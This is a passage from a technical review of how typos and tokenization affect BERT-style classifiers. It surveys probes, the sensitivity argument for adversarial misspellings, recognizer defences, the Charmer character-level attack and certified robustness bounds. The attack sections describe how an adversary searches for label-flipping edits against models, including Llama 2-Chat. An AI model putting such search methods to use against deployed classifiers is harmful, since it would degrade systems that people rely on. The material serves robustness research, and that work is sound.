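Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on the smaller, uncased version of BERT with three datasets. IMDB consists of full-length film reviews and SST-2 of single sentences from reviews, and the task in both is to tell positive from negative. STS-B consists of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, and the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings.

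| Characters replaced | IMDB (F1) | SST-2 (F1) | STS-B (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 22.5% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Random guessing between two equally common labels gives an F1 of about 0.5, so by 15 per cent noise the IMDB classifier was doing no better than chance. F1 fell faster on IMDB than on SST-2, which is odd because reviewers usually give their verdict more than once in a long review. Length may be part of the reason, since BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the extra tokens from misspelled words could have pushed the end of a long review out of its input.

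These classifiers had been trained on text with typos, so unfamiliarity with typos can't explain their poor scores. But the typos made the training examples harder to learn from and the test examples harder to classify, and the scores combine both effects.

The experiment also has no comparison model, so BERT's low scores on the corrupted text don't show that the tokenizer is the reason. When 22.5 per cent of characters are wrong, about 72 per cent of five-letter words contain an error, and people would struggle with such text too.

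Kumar and colleagues tried to test the tokenizer directly by replacing WordPiece with two alternatives on STS-B. One split text only at spaces, and the other cut words into runs of up to six characters. Both did worse than WordPiece. At 10 per cent noise, the correlation was 0.65 with WordPiece, 0.41 with whole words and 0.46 with character runs.

This is weak evidence about the merits of the three tokenizers, because Kumar and colleagues did not retrain BERT. The model still had vectors only for WordPiece tokens, so most of the new tokenizers' output became the unknown-word token. Even on clean text, the correlation fell from 0.89 with WordPiece to 0.69 with whole words and 0.73 with character runs. The paper also gives conflicting scores for WordPiece at 20 per cent noise, 0.29 in one table and 0.39 in another. If the lower figure is right, WordPiece kept 33 per cent of its clean score,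 about the same as the alternatives, which kept 32 and 34 per cent.

To find out whether strange spellings are a problem in themselves, researchers have to build the vocabulary and train the model on the same strangely spelled text. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, did this with small BERTs. They rewrote English Wikipedia by putting the inner letters of every word with at least four letters in alphabetical order, which always turns "people" into "pelope". They built a WordPiece vocabulary from the rewritten text and trained a model on it from scratch. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the model averaged 67.5, compared with 71.2 for one trained the same way on ordinary text. With four times as much training it reached 70.9, though the ordinary model did not get the extra training.

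The new vocabulary has a token for the distorted spelling "pelope", which appeared in the training text wherever "people" would have been. A BERT model can evidently learn a distorted spelling almost as well as a normal one if the distortion is always the same. Accidental typos are harder because "people" can be misspelled in dozens of ways, and most of those misspellings have no token of their own.

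### Sorting misspellings by the tokens they keep

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, designed a more precise test, the CoLeS probe. It compares the tokens of a correctly spelled word, S, with the tokens of a misspelling, S′, and divides them into three sets:

kept = S ∩ S′, lost = S − kept, added = S′ − kept.

Repeated tokens count separately. The type of damage depends on which sets are empty.

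| Type | Example | Kept | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (the correct word was a single token) | tasty → taaasty | none | `tasty` | `ta`, `aa`, `sty` |
| Complete (it was several tokens, all lost) | stun → stunn | none | `s`, `tun` | `stu`, `nn` |
| Partial | effectiveness → efeectiveness | `iveness` | `effect` | `efe`, `ect` |
| Additive, inside the word | insubstantial → insuubstantial | `ins`, `ub`, `stan`, `tial` | none | `u` |
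| Additive, at the end | hilarious → hilariousss | `hil`, `ario`, `us` | none | `s`, `s` |
| Missing | insubstantial → insstantial | `ins`, `stan`, `tial` | `ub` | none |

"Intact" is a confusing name because it describes the word before the typo. "Natuee" belongs in this group because "nature" was a single token and the misspelling shares no tokens with it. The "missing" type was so rare that Li and colleagues left it out of their tests.

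Li and colleagues misspelled words from a list of positive and negative terms. In some words they made a single typing error away from the first and last letters, either hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. For others, they collected stretched spellings such as "amazinggg" from 1.6 million tweets. With BERT's tokenizer, 36 per cent of the typing errors caused intact damage, 14 per cent caused complete damage and 49 per cent caused partial damage, which leaves at least one original token in place. The share of intact damage is probably higher in ordinary prose, judging by Kumar and colleagues' example sentence, in which 11 of the 12 words have a single token when spelled correctly.

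The probe measures the harm in two ways. One is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the correct and misspelled word, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a word has several tokens, the probe averages their vectors. The other is the accuracy of a sentiment classifier given the misspelled word alone. Li and colleagues counted only words that the classifier had labelled correctly before the misspelling, so the accuracy would be 100 per cent if misspelling did no damage. Each table cell gives the similarity and then the accuracy.

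| Damage | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.29 / 56% | 0.54 / 66% | 0.41 / 61% |
| Complete | 0.41 / 65% | 0.66 / 60% | 0.47 / 63% |
| Partial | 0.58 / 80% | 0.76 / 75% | 0.62 / 76% |
| Additive | 0.69 / 91% | 0.85 / 95% | 0.74 / 93% |
| Baseline similarity (to "the") | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The classifiers did worse when a misspelling kept fewer of a word's original tokens, as the tokenization account predicts. They were right 56 to 66 per cent of the time when it kept none, which is not far above guessing, at least 75 per cent when it kept some, and at least 91 per cent when it kept them all. The pattern holds for three models with three different tokenizers. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of losing tokens from the effects of other properties of the words. For example, longer words are more likely to have several tokens, and one wrong letter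 is a smaller part of a long word.

### Why the similarity scores need care

The table might seem to show that RoBERTa preserves meaning better than BERT, since its similarities are higher in every row. They aren't comparable, because some models give all words similar vectors. Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of a part c that all words share and a part u of its own. If two words are unrelated, so that their own parts are perpendicular to each other and to c, and those parts have equal length, their cosine similarity is

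|c|² / (|c|² + |u|²).

Two unrelated words have a similarity of 0.5 when c is as long as u, and 0.9 when c is three times as long. In an extreme case from an appendix by Li and colleagues, RoBERTa's similarity between correct and misspelled words is 1 for every kind of error.

Li and colleagues therefore added a baseline for each model, the similarity between the correct word and the unrelated word "the". They conclude that all three models retain more meaning than the baseline when a misspelling keeps every original token. Their figures support this for RoBERTa and ALBERT but not for BERT, whose similarity of 0.69 equals its baseline.

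The baseline is a doubtful measure of meaning. With partial damage, BERT's similarity was 0.58, well below the 0.69 for "the", yet the classifier still got 80 per cent of the words right. The vectors must still have contained much information about sentiment that cosine similarity didn't capture.

One likely reason is that similarity also depends on how many tokens a word has. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* compared vectors for correctly spelled words and found that two split words were generally more similar to each other than two whole words were. "The" is a single token, as is every correct word in the intact group, while misspellings usually have several. This difference could partly explain why a misspelling would be further from the correct word than "the" is.

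### Why common words are vulnerable

Words with a single token are mostly common ones, and they had the lowest similarity in all three models. Li and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain this. BERT can retrieve the meaning of a single-token word directly from its learned vector, but it has to compute the meaning of a split word from the pieces. A typo in "nature" splits the word, so BERT has to compute a meaning it has always retrieved, using pieces it has never combined for that purpose. BERT already computes the meaning of "effectiveness" from pieces, and one of those pieces survives the typo.

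In *Semantics or Spelling?* (2024), Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel swapped a single character in a word and measured how much its contextual embedding changed. The fewer tokens the word had, the more its embedding changed. This fits how tokenization works, since a swapped character can take away the only token of a one-token word but might take away only one token of a four-token word.

BERT's classification accuracy was lower with intact damage than with complete damage, 56 per cent to 65, but RoBERTa's was higher, 66 per cent to 60. These results support the claim that losing every token is harmful, but give only mixed support to the claim that damage to common words does more harm than damage to rare words that lose all their tokens. Every original token is gone in both groups, so the loss of tokens can't explain a difference between them. The low similarity for intact damage may be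 partly an effect of comparing one token with several, because the correct word always has one token.

Splitting also does not always produce a poor vector. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* found that BERT often represented correctly spelled split words less well than whole words, but the reverse was true for nouns with several meanings. BERT had at least some chance to learn those combinations of pieces from its training text, but little or no chance to learn the combinations that typos produce.

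### Extra tokens

A misspelling can lower accuracy even if it keeps every original token and only adds others. In Li and colleagues' tests, BERT's accuracy was 91 per cent when the extra tokens came at the end of a word and 74 per cent when they came inside it. The corresponding figures were 94 and 82 per cent for ALBERT, and 100 and 95 per cent for RoBERTa.

The order of the tokens may explain this. In "hilariousss", `hil`, `ario` and `us` stay side by side, as they were when the word appeared in BERT's training, and the two extra tokens follow. In "insuubstantial", the extra `u` separates tokens that were adjacent and shifts the later ones by one place. However, this comparison rests on few words, because spellings with extra tokens inside the word made up at most 2 per cent of the stretched spellings for any model, and the share for BERT rounded to zero.

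The number of extra tokens also mattered. Li and colleagues found 23 words with at least three stretched spellings that differed only in how often the same extra token appeared, such as "amazing" with more and more copies of `gg`. For 17 of these words, ranking the spellings by number of extra tokens gave the same order as ranking them by similarity to the correct word.

They also examined the ten best-preserved and ten worst-preserved stretched spellings with partial damage, and the same for additive damage. All the best cases had a single added token. The worst averaged 3.8 added tokens with partial damage and 8.7 with additive damage, and the classifier mislabelled every one. Two of the best cases, "snobbish" and "upsetting", are correct spellings that the probe treated as typos because the word list misspells them as "snobish" and "upseting". A few such pairs wouldn't change the overall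 pattern, but they make partial damage look slightly milder than it is.

### Can the surrounding words repair the damage?

The CoLeS probe mostly tests words on their own, whereas BERT usually receives a whole sentence. It might be able to use the neighbouring words to work out what a misspelled word was meant to be.

Sperduti and Moreo measured how well BERT can identify a missing word from the words around it. They collected about 2.6 million sentences containing words such as "form" and "from", which become identical when their inner letters are put in alphabetical order. They blanked out the word and checked which candidate BERT assigned the highest probability. Without any fine-tuning, BERT chose the right one 96.6 per cent of the time. It did much worse on some pairs, choosing correctly only 39 per cent of the time when the right word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre".

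Recovering a misspelled word is harder than the task Sperduti and Moreo gave BERT. They gave it a short list of candidates and a blank where the word had been, surrounded by correctly spelled words. A typo puts misleading tokens in place of the blank, and in noisy text the surrounding words may be misspelled too.

Context is also least informative about the words that matter most to a sentiment classifier, because almost any opinion fits a sentence like "The film was ___". In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 points, even though the rest of the sentence was spelled correctly.

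In some tasks, the text contains more clues to the correct label than in others. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report tests in which they added typos to whole sentences from SST-2 and from AG-News, where the task is to identify a news story's topic. The accuracy of their BERT classifiers changed as follows.

| Noise | SST-2 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 95% |
| Neighbouring keys | 66% | 88% |
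| Swapped letters | 71% | 89% |
| Repeated letter | 63% | 88% |

Their sample sentences suggest why. One news story mentions a pension, unions, workers and a parent firm, and the typos leave those words intact, so the story is still clearly about business. In one film review, the director "jazzes it up adroitly", and the typos hit both "jazzes" and "adroitly", which express most of the praise.

RoBERTa did not benefit in the same way. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy by a similar amount on both datasets, from 85 to 66 per cent on SST-2 and from 80 to 62 per cent on AG-News. Its score on clean AG-News text was 15 points below BERT's, so there may have been a problem with how the RoBERTa news classifier was trained. For BERT, at least, context seems to make up for much of the damage when several words indicate the same answer, but for little of it when the answer depends on one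 or two words.

### Unfamiliar tokens without a misspelling

A typo changes both the letters of a word and how the tokenizer splits it. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the spelling and changing only the split, for example by giving a model `prob` and `able` instead of its usual token `probable`. If unfamiliar splits were enough to destroy meaning, correctly spelled text split this way should be as hard for a model as text full of typos.

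Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tried this with OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They randomly changed how programming problems were cut into tokens and measured how far this moved the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, then did the same with typos. As pretraining went on, the average shift from both shrank in the earlier layers they examined but never disappeared, and in the last layer it grew. The model had trained only on the standard cuts, so it must have learned something about how its tokens are spelled. It still solved many of the problems from recut prompts, and further training improved its results with both the standard and the unusual cuts.

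*Broken Tokens?* (2025) went further and cut text into single characters. On Chinese versions of two benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 77.8 to 74.2 on general knowledge and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics. Chinese is an easy case, since a Chinese character, unlike an English letter, usually has a meaning of its own.

Both models are more than 60 times the size of the smaller BERT, so BERT may not share their tolerance. Still, the results show that a subword model can tolerate re-segmentation if it has learned how its tokens relate to one another. *Kronecker Embeddings* also supports this, because its byte-based vectors made a model more stable without changing how typos split words into tokens. BERT's difficulty would then come from the combination of re-segmentation and vectors that don't reflect spelling.

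Subword models also differ a good deal from one another. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned four of them and PIXEL on clean text, then tested them all on the same misspelled examples. The table shows accuracy on clean text and at the highest typo rate.

| Model | Film-review sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 → 73.5 | 76.2 → 58.1 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 90.2 → 78.4 | 73.6 → 59.6 |
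| XLM-R (multilingual) | 92.8 → 81.1 | 78.1 → 62.8 |
| RoBERTa | 93.9 → 86.1 | 83.2 → 67.2 |
| PIXEL | 85.5 → 82.6 | 62.2 → 57.8 |

PIXEL lost the least, as expected if subword tokenization causes BERT's weakness. But RoBERTa lost only 7.8 points on sentiment, compared with BERT's 18.8, and RoBERTa remained more accurate than PIXEL on both tasks. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT was much smaller on sentence pairs, where it lost 16.0 points and BERT lost 18.1. In Moradi and Samwald's question-classification test, RoBERTa lost slightly more than BERT.

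Cutting English words into smaller pieces might explain some of the multilingual models' resilience, since *TokSuite* found that tokenizers which keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable. It doesn't explain why RoBERTa's loss on sentiment was smaller than BERT's, because in Li and colleagues' tests 46 per cent of typing errors removed a whole-word token from RoBERTa's input, compared with 36 per cent for BERT.

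## The case that finer input units give an attacker more choices

A model that takes in characters or word fragments can use the undamaged part of a misspelled word. But almost every misspelling also gives it a different input, and Pruthi and colleagues argued in 2019 that this helps an adversary who can choose the misspelling. A model with a plain word list turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown-word token, so an adversary gains almost nothing by trying a second one. Against a character or subword model, the adversary can keep trying misspellings until one changes the label.

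If finer input units give an attacker more choices, BERT and ELMo share a weakness that models with coarser units lack, and this weakness should grow as the attacker is allowed more edits. A spelling corrector should then protect a classifier both by correcting words and by reducing the number of different inputs the attacker can produce.

### Counting the adversary's choices

Accuracy under attack depends only on the most damaging misspelling of each sentence, so an extra choice can lower it but never raise it. In a rough model where each distinct input has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing the label, the label has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten inputs (0.99¹⁰), but only a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200. In practice, extra choices help the attacker less than this because misspellings of the same word resemble one another.

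Pruthi and colleagues count the choices with a quantity they call sensitivity:

S = E [ u(s′₁, …, s′ₙ) / n ].

Here s′₁ to s′ₙ are the permitted misspellings of a sentence, u is the number of distinct inputs they give the classifier, and E is the average over sentences.

An adversary can swap the two inner letters of "bold", delete one of them, or replace one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. These edits give ten misspellings: blod, bld, bod, bild, bpld, bkld, blld, bokd, bood and bopd.

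| Model | Distinct inputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Word list with none of the ten | 1 | 0.1 |
| Word list that includes "bod" | 2 | 0.2 |
| Characters or subword tokens | 10 | 1.0 |

BERT belongs in the last row because joining its tokens gives back the spelling, so two spellings can't share the same tokens unless both become the unknown-word token, which is rare. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) notes that ELMo has no fixed vocabulary, so it belongs there too. If the adversary could also insert a letter inside the word, "bold" would have 76 more misspellings. All would be new inputs to BERT and ELMo, but nearly all would be the same input to the word list.

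Sensitivity does not measure how much the inputs differ. If ELMo gave the ten misspellings ten nearly identical vectors, its sensitivity would still be 1, but the adversary would gain little from having ten to try.

### One chosen edit against four kinds of input

Pruthi and colleagues tested the argument on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained three small LSTM classifiers and fine-tuned BERT as a fourth. The first LSTM classifier looked up a vector for each word, the second built each word's vector from its characters, and the third joined the two vectors. The adversary searched for the most damaging one or two edits to the inner letters of longer words.

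| Input | Clean accuracy | After one edit | Retention | After two edits | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 74% | 40.2% | 51% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 70% | 35.6% | 44% |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 51% | 24.6% | 27% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 46% | 14.0% | 20% |

BERT was the most accurate model on clean text by almost ten points, but after one edit it was much less accurate than the word-list model. A program that always answered "positive" would also have beaten BERT on the edited text, because it would get about half the sentences right and no misspelling could change its answer.

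The edits had little effect on how people read the reviews' sentiment. People identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews that the adversary had altered and a classifier had then mislabelled, and in 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

The results for each type of edit are better evidence for the argument than the overall ranking is. "Beautiful" has six possible inner swaps and seven inner deletions, but about 200 inner insertions. If the number of choices matters, insertions should harm every model except the word-list model much more than swaps do. The table gives accuracy after one chosen edit of each type.

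| Input | Swap | Deletion | Neighbouring key | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 64.3% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Words and characters | 63.9% | 62.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 64.1% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 46.2% |
| Characters | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.8% |

The word-list model scored 4.3 points lower with insertions than with swaps, BERT 17.9 points lower and the character model 19.8 points lower. When Moradi and Samwald placed errors at random, insertions and neighbouring-key errors harmed BERT about equally on three of their five tasks, which suggests that insertions are not inherently worse for BERT than other errors. When Pruthi and colleagues' adversary chose the error, insertions lowered BERT's score by 8.1 points more than neighbouring-key errors did.

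The model that combined words and characters fits this argument less well. Like the character model, it receives every misspelling as a distinct input, which gives the adversary many choices, yet it was almost as hard to attack as the word-list model. Perhaps it relied mainly on its word vectors, which the adversary could change in only a few ways.

### What the ranking says about ELMo

Pruthi and colleagues did not test ELMo, and their character model is a poor substitute for it. The character model represented each character with 32 numbers and was trained only on a few thousand labelled reviews, whereas ELMo was trained on about 30 million sentences. It was also the least accurate of the four models on clean text, so it may have got many answers right only by a small margin, which a small change could reverse.

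The comparison between BERT and the word-list model does not isolate the effect of the input unit, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining. Moradi and Samwald found that ELMo lost less accuracy than BERT under random errors, but an adversary who can search for damaging errors might still find ELMo easy to attack.

A later paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020), comes closer to testing a pretrained model with character input. It attacked classifiers built on BERT models that take in single Chinese characters, and found that the classifiers were not robust. So pretraining on characters is not enough protection by itself, though the result may not carry over to English.

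*Char2Subword* (2020) offers some evidence against this. It replaced mBERT's input vectors with vectors built from characters, and attacked both versions on sentiment in mixed Spanish and English. The ordinary mBERT's score fell from 56.1 to 39.3 per cent, while the character-based version's fell less, from 57.7 to 45.3. However, the attack, DeepWordBug, finds the most influential words and puts a random typo in them rather than searching among their possible misspellings, so it makes little use of the extra choices that a character model offers.

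*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) gave a byte-level model and a conventional subword model, each with 7 billion parameters, programming problems in five altered versions, and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all five. The byte-level model's score fell from 26.2 to 18.7 per cent and the subword model's from 32.9 to 14.9. Changes to spacing and indentation caused most of the gap. This test has a similar limit, since it used only five versions of each problem and is therefore weak evidence about an adversary who can search through thousands. It also did not involve classification.

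### A word recognizer in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a separate network that predicts the intended words and passes them to the classifier. For each word, it takes in the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. An LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions then uses the neighbouring words to choose the most likely word from a vocabulary of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained the network to restore the original words in film reviews to which they had added random errors.

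Some words are not in this vocabulary, and the recognizer then outputs "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling such words:

- Pass the original string to the classifier unchanged.
- Ask a second, "background" recognizer, trained on a larger set of film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,000 words.
- Substitute a neutral word, "a", which says nothing about whether a review is positive.

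The table compares the models when the adversary can make one edit of any type. Sensitivity, given as a percentage, differs between BERT and the word-list model because the word-list model treats all unknown strings as the same.

| Unknown words | Words wrong | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Sensitivity, word list | Accuracy, word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3 | 68.0% | 11.3 | 63.2% |
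| Background recognizer | 6.9% | 14.7 | 73.0% | 13.1 | 59.6% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3 | 75.0% | 11.3 | 63.2% |

Replacing unknown words with the neutral word "a" raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 45.8 to 75.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean text from 90.3 to 88.3 per cent. The background recognizer made the fewest mistakes but protected BERT less well than the neutral word did, and it gave the word-list model the least protection of the three. It can turn a misspelling into any of 78,000 words, which gives the adversary more wrong words to aim for. Using "a" loses the original word, but the adversary can't control the replacement.

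Lower sensitivity went with higher accuracy under attack for both models in the table, but not for the classifier that combined words and characters. That classifier's accuracy was 61.5 per cent whether unknown words were passed on unchanged or replaced with the neutral word, even though its sensitivity was almost three times as high when they were passed on.

Sensitivities are also hard to compare across types of edit, because even a recognizer that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 1/n, where n is the number of possible edits. With the neutral word, for instance, sensitivity was 17.5 per cent for swaps and 0.8 per cent for insertions. The recognizer gives the same answer for every inner swap of a word, so its sensitivity to swaps was as low as possible. The figure is high only because a word has so few possible swaps.

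Other defences helped BERT less. An off-the-shelf spelling corrector raised accuracy after one edit to 67.0 per cent. Adding randomly misspelled examples to the training data instead lowered accuracy to 41.0 per cent, and adding examples that had fooled the model raised it only to 47.0 per cent.

The recognizer can also lower accuracy on clean text. On 200 pairs of sentences that BERT had to judge as paraphrases or not, two edits cut its accuracy from 89.0 to 31.0 per cent. When the recognizer used the neutral word, BERT kept 82.5 per cent accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean text fell to 84.0 per cent because the recognizer altered some correctly spelled names. In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) put the same kind of recognizer in front of BERT for a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, and clean accuracy fell from 90.7 to 84.0 per cent.

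*NeuSpell* (2020), a spelling-correction toolkit, includes a corrector built on ELMo that beat Pruthi and colleagues' recognizers in most cases in the same attack set-up. So ELMo's embeddings can help defend a classifier, whether or not a classifier built directly on them is easy to attack.

### Attacks with looser rules

The recognizer's success depended heavily on which edits the rules allowed. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, introduced an attack called Charmer that can insert, delete or replace any character, including spaces, punctuation and the first letter of a word. For a text of L characters and an alphabet of A symbols, the number of single edits is at most

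(2L + 1)(A + 1),

because the adversary can change any of the L characters or insert a new one in any of the L + 1 gaps. A sentence of 100 characters with a 60-symbol alphabet has up to 12,261.

To save time, Charmer first inserts a space at each position and records how much this worsens the classifier's prediction. It keeps the 20 positions where the space did the most damage, tries every symbol at each, and makes the most damaging change. If the classifier still gives the correct label, Charmer repeats the process on the altered text, making up to ten edits in all.

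On film-review sentiment, a single edit fooled BERT on 64 per cent of the sentences it had labelled correctly, which would lower its accuracy from 92.4 to about 33 per cent. With up to ten edits, Charmer fooled BERT every time and RoBERTa 99.5 per cent of the time, using fewer than two edits on average for each. A faster version of Charmer fooled the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 95 per cent of sentences, so greater size gave little protection.

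The next table shows how often Charmer's attacks succeeded against a BERT classifier with Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer in front of it. The first row uses limits much like those in the original experiment, and each later row except the last relaxes one of them.

| Rules | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original limits | 70.3% |
| May edit the same word twice | 74.1% |
| May edit words of under four letters | 74.6% |
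| May edit last letters | 93.9% |
| May edit first letters | 98.6% |
| May use symbols other than lowercase letters | 99.2% |
| No limits | 100% |

The recognizer's weak points match its design. It relies on the first and last letters, and its training examples had errors only inside words. It also corrects one word at a time, so it can't rejoin a word split by an inserted space.

Looser rules make an attack stronger but not always more realistic. Pruthi and colleagues chose their limits to keep each word readable, whereas Charmer's rules are meant only to keep the text as a whole close to the original. Both attacks also rely on testing many versions of a message on the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary may get only a few attempts, which would make having more choices less useful.

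Charmer's success rates are too close to perfect to compare the models' robustness, and the other models attacked this way are mostly subword models as well. For example, *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) found ALBERT easier to attack than RoBERTa and XLNet, though all three were easy to attack.

One comparison of BERT with RoBERTa does isolate the effect of the adversary's choices. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) tested an attack that replaces letters with accented versions. It worked on RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps accents, but not on uncased BERT, whose tokenizer first removes them. BERT therefore received the same input for every accented version of a word, leaving the adversary nothing to choose between. Encodings that deliberately merge similar spellings use the same principle.

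### Many choices without much harm

Training can make a classifier harder to attack without reducing the adversary's choices. The Charmer experiments included a BERT trained on damaging edits that the attack found during training. A single edit then fooled it on 20 per cent of sentences, down from 64 per cent, while its accuracy on clean text fell from 92.4 to 87.2 per cent. Its accuracy under attack was therefore about 69 per cent, roughly double the original figure, even though every misspelling was still a distinct input.

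Pruthi and colleagues had gained almost nothing from adversarial training. They reported that their models learned the attacked training examples but did not generalize to attacks on new words. The later experiment probably had many more training examples, which may be why it worked better. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) trains on chosen edits with less computation by using the model's gradient to estimate which single-character change would do the most harm.

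An adversary who controls the tokens directly can have many choices without changing the spelling. They can cut "revolution" into `re`, `v`, `ol` and `ution`, and the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the length of the text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that random unusual cuts lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8 per cent on questions about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on varied cuts, accuracy stayed nearly constant and clean accuracy did not suffer. The training method mattered more when an adversary picked the cuts. Models trained on an even sample of possible cuts did much better than models trained with a method that favoured some cuts and never produced others.

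Ma and colleagues reached a more sweeping conclusion, that robustness and sensitivity are not significantly correlated. Their model, CharBERT, adds a character-based channel to BERT and learns to restore misspelled words. Of the three models for which they measured sensitivity, CharBERT was the most robust and also the most sensitive. But they used "sensitivity" to mean something else, the average of

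(1 − cos(h, h′)) / 2,

where h and h′ are a word's vectors before and after noise is added. This measures how far a vector moves, not how many distinct inputs an adversary can create. Their noise was also random, so the experiment does not test whether having more choices helps an adversary.

### Guarantees against every possible edit

A failed attack doesn't show that a classifier is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no edit within a certain limit can change the label. They usually measure edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

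A computer can try every possible single edit to a text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, counted up to 33,742 such edits for a film-review sentence and up to 85,686 for a news story. With two edits, the search became too slow to finish.

Their method, LipsLev, instead limits how much one edit can change the classifier's scores. Let g be the correct label's lead over another label. If one edit can change g by at most G, the correct label stays ahead for at least

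⌊g / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a lead of 2.7 and a G of 1, for example, no two edits can change the label. LipsLev finds G by multiplying together a limit for each layer of the network. During training, it divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps G at 1 or below.

LipsLev works for small character CNNs with a single convolutional layer. On news topics, the best version classified 74.8 per cent of clean stories correctly. Testing every possible one-character edit showed that 62.1 per cent were safe from one edit, but LipsLev could guarantee this for only 38.8 per cent. For two edits, it could guarantee safety for 13.9 per cent. The guarantees are valid but cautious, since each layer's limit is calculated for the worst case.

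One of these networks, which takes characters as input, had a clean accuracy of 70.0 per cent on film reviews, almost the same as Pruthi and colleagues' character model. It kept 48.8 per cent after the worst possible single edit, while the earlier model kept 32.6 per cent under much stricter rules on edits. The two networks have different designs, but the result shows that a character model can lose less than a third of its accuracy even when an attacker has tens of thousands of edits to choose from. However, the limits used in training lowered accuracy on clean text, from about 87 per cent to 67 per cent in a separate test of the same kind of network.

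LipsLev doesn't cover BERT or ELMo. BERT's tokenizer merges characters before the network receives them, and the standard Transformer has no finite limit on how much its output can change. The proof applies only to convolutional layers, and ELMo also has LSTMs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from October 2026, still describes the method as a first step for text.

Guarantees for large pretrained models rely on voting. In *AdaptDel* (2025), Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues make thousands of copies of a text, delete random tokens from each, classify what remains with RoBERTa, and take the most common label. Two texts that differ in one token become identical whenever that token is deleted, so changing one token can shift only a limited share of the votes. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty because it is based on a sample of the possible deletions. AdaptDel deletes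 more from longer texts, and its guarantee covers on average over 50 per cent more edits than those of earlier methods such as *CERT-ED* (2024), with at most a small loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

These guarantees count edits to tokens, though, and one typo can change several tokens. Suppose that a label has a share v of the votes, that each token has a probability p of deletion, and that a typo replaces a tokens with b new ones. The label's share after the typo is at least

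p^(b − a) · (v − 1 + p^a).

If p is 0.9 and the typo replaces one token with one other, the label keeps its majority as long as v was above 60 per cent. If the typo replaces one token with three, as "natuee" for "nature" did in BERT's input, v must have been above about 72 per cent. The guarantee in *CluCERT* (2025) covers only the substitution of one token for another, so it does not apply to a typo that changes the number of tokens.

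Tao and colleagues measured how much noise changes the token sequence. The edit distance between the original and noisy WordPiece sequences was 9 per cent of the sequence's length when they altered a tenth of the words, and 72 per cent when they altered a tenth of the characters. Much of the difference arises because noise in a tenth of the characters affects far more than a tenth of the words. Even so, a guarantee that covers a few token edits would protect a text from very few typos.

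## The case that training on noise matters more than the input unit

ELMo's character CNN can preserve the undamaged part of a misspelled word, but training never directly rewards it for doing so. ELMo learned to predict words from their neighbours in mostly correct text, where words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. "Though" and "through" differ by one letter but appear in different contexts, so a network that predicts their neighbours well has to give them different vectors. Unless "wondwrful" appears in the training text, training provides no evidence that the second "w" is a typo.

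On this view, a model tolerates misspellings mainly because it has trained on them, whatever its input unit. If so, adding noise to the training text should help more than changing the input unit, and should help most with the kinds of error included in training.

### A character CNN before and after noise training

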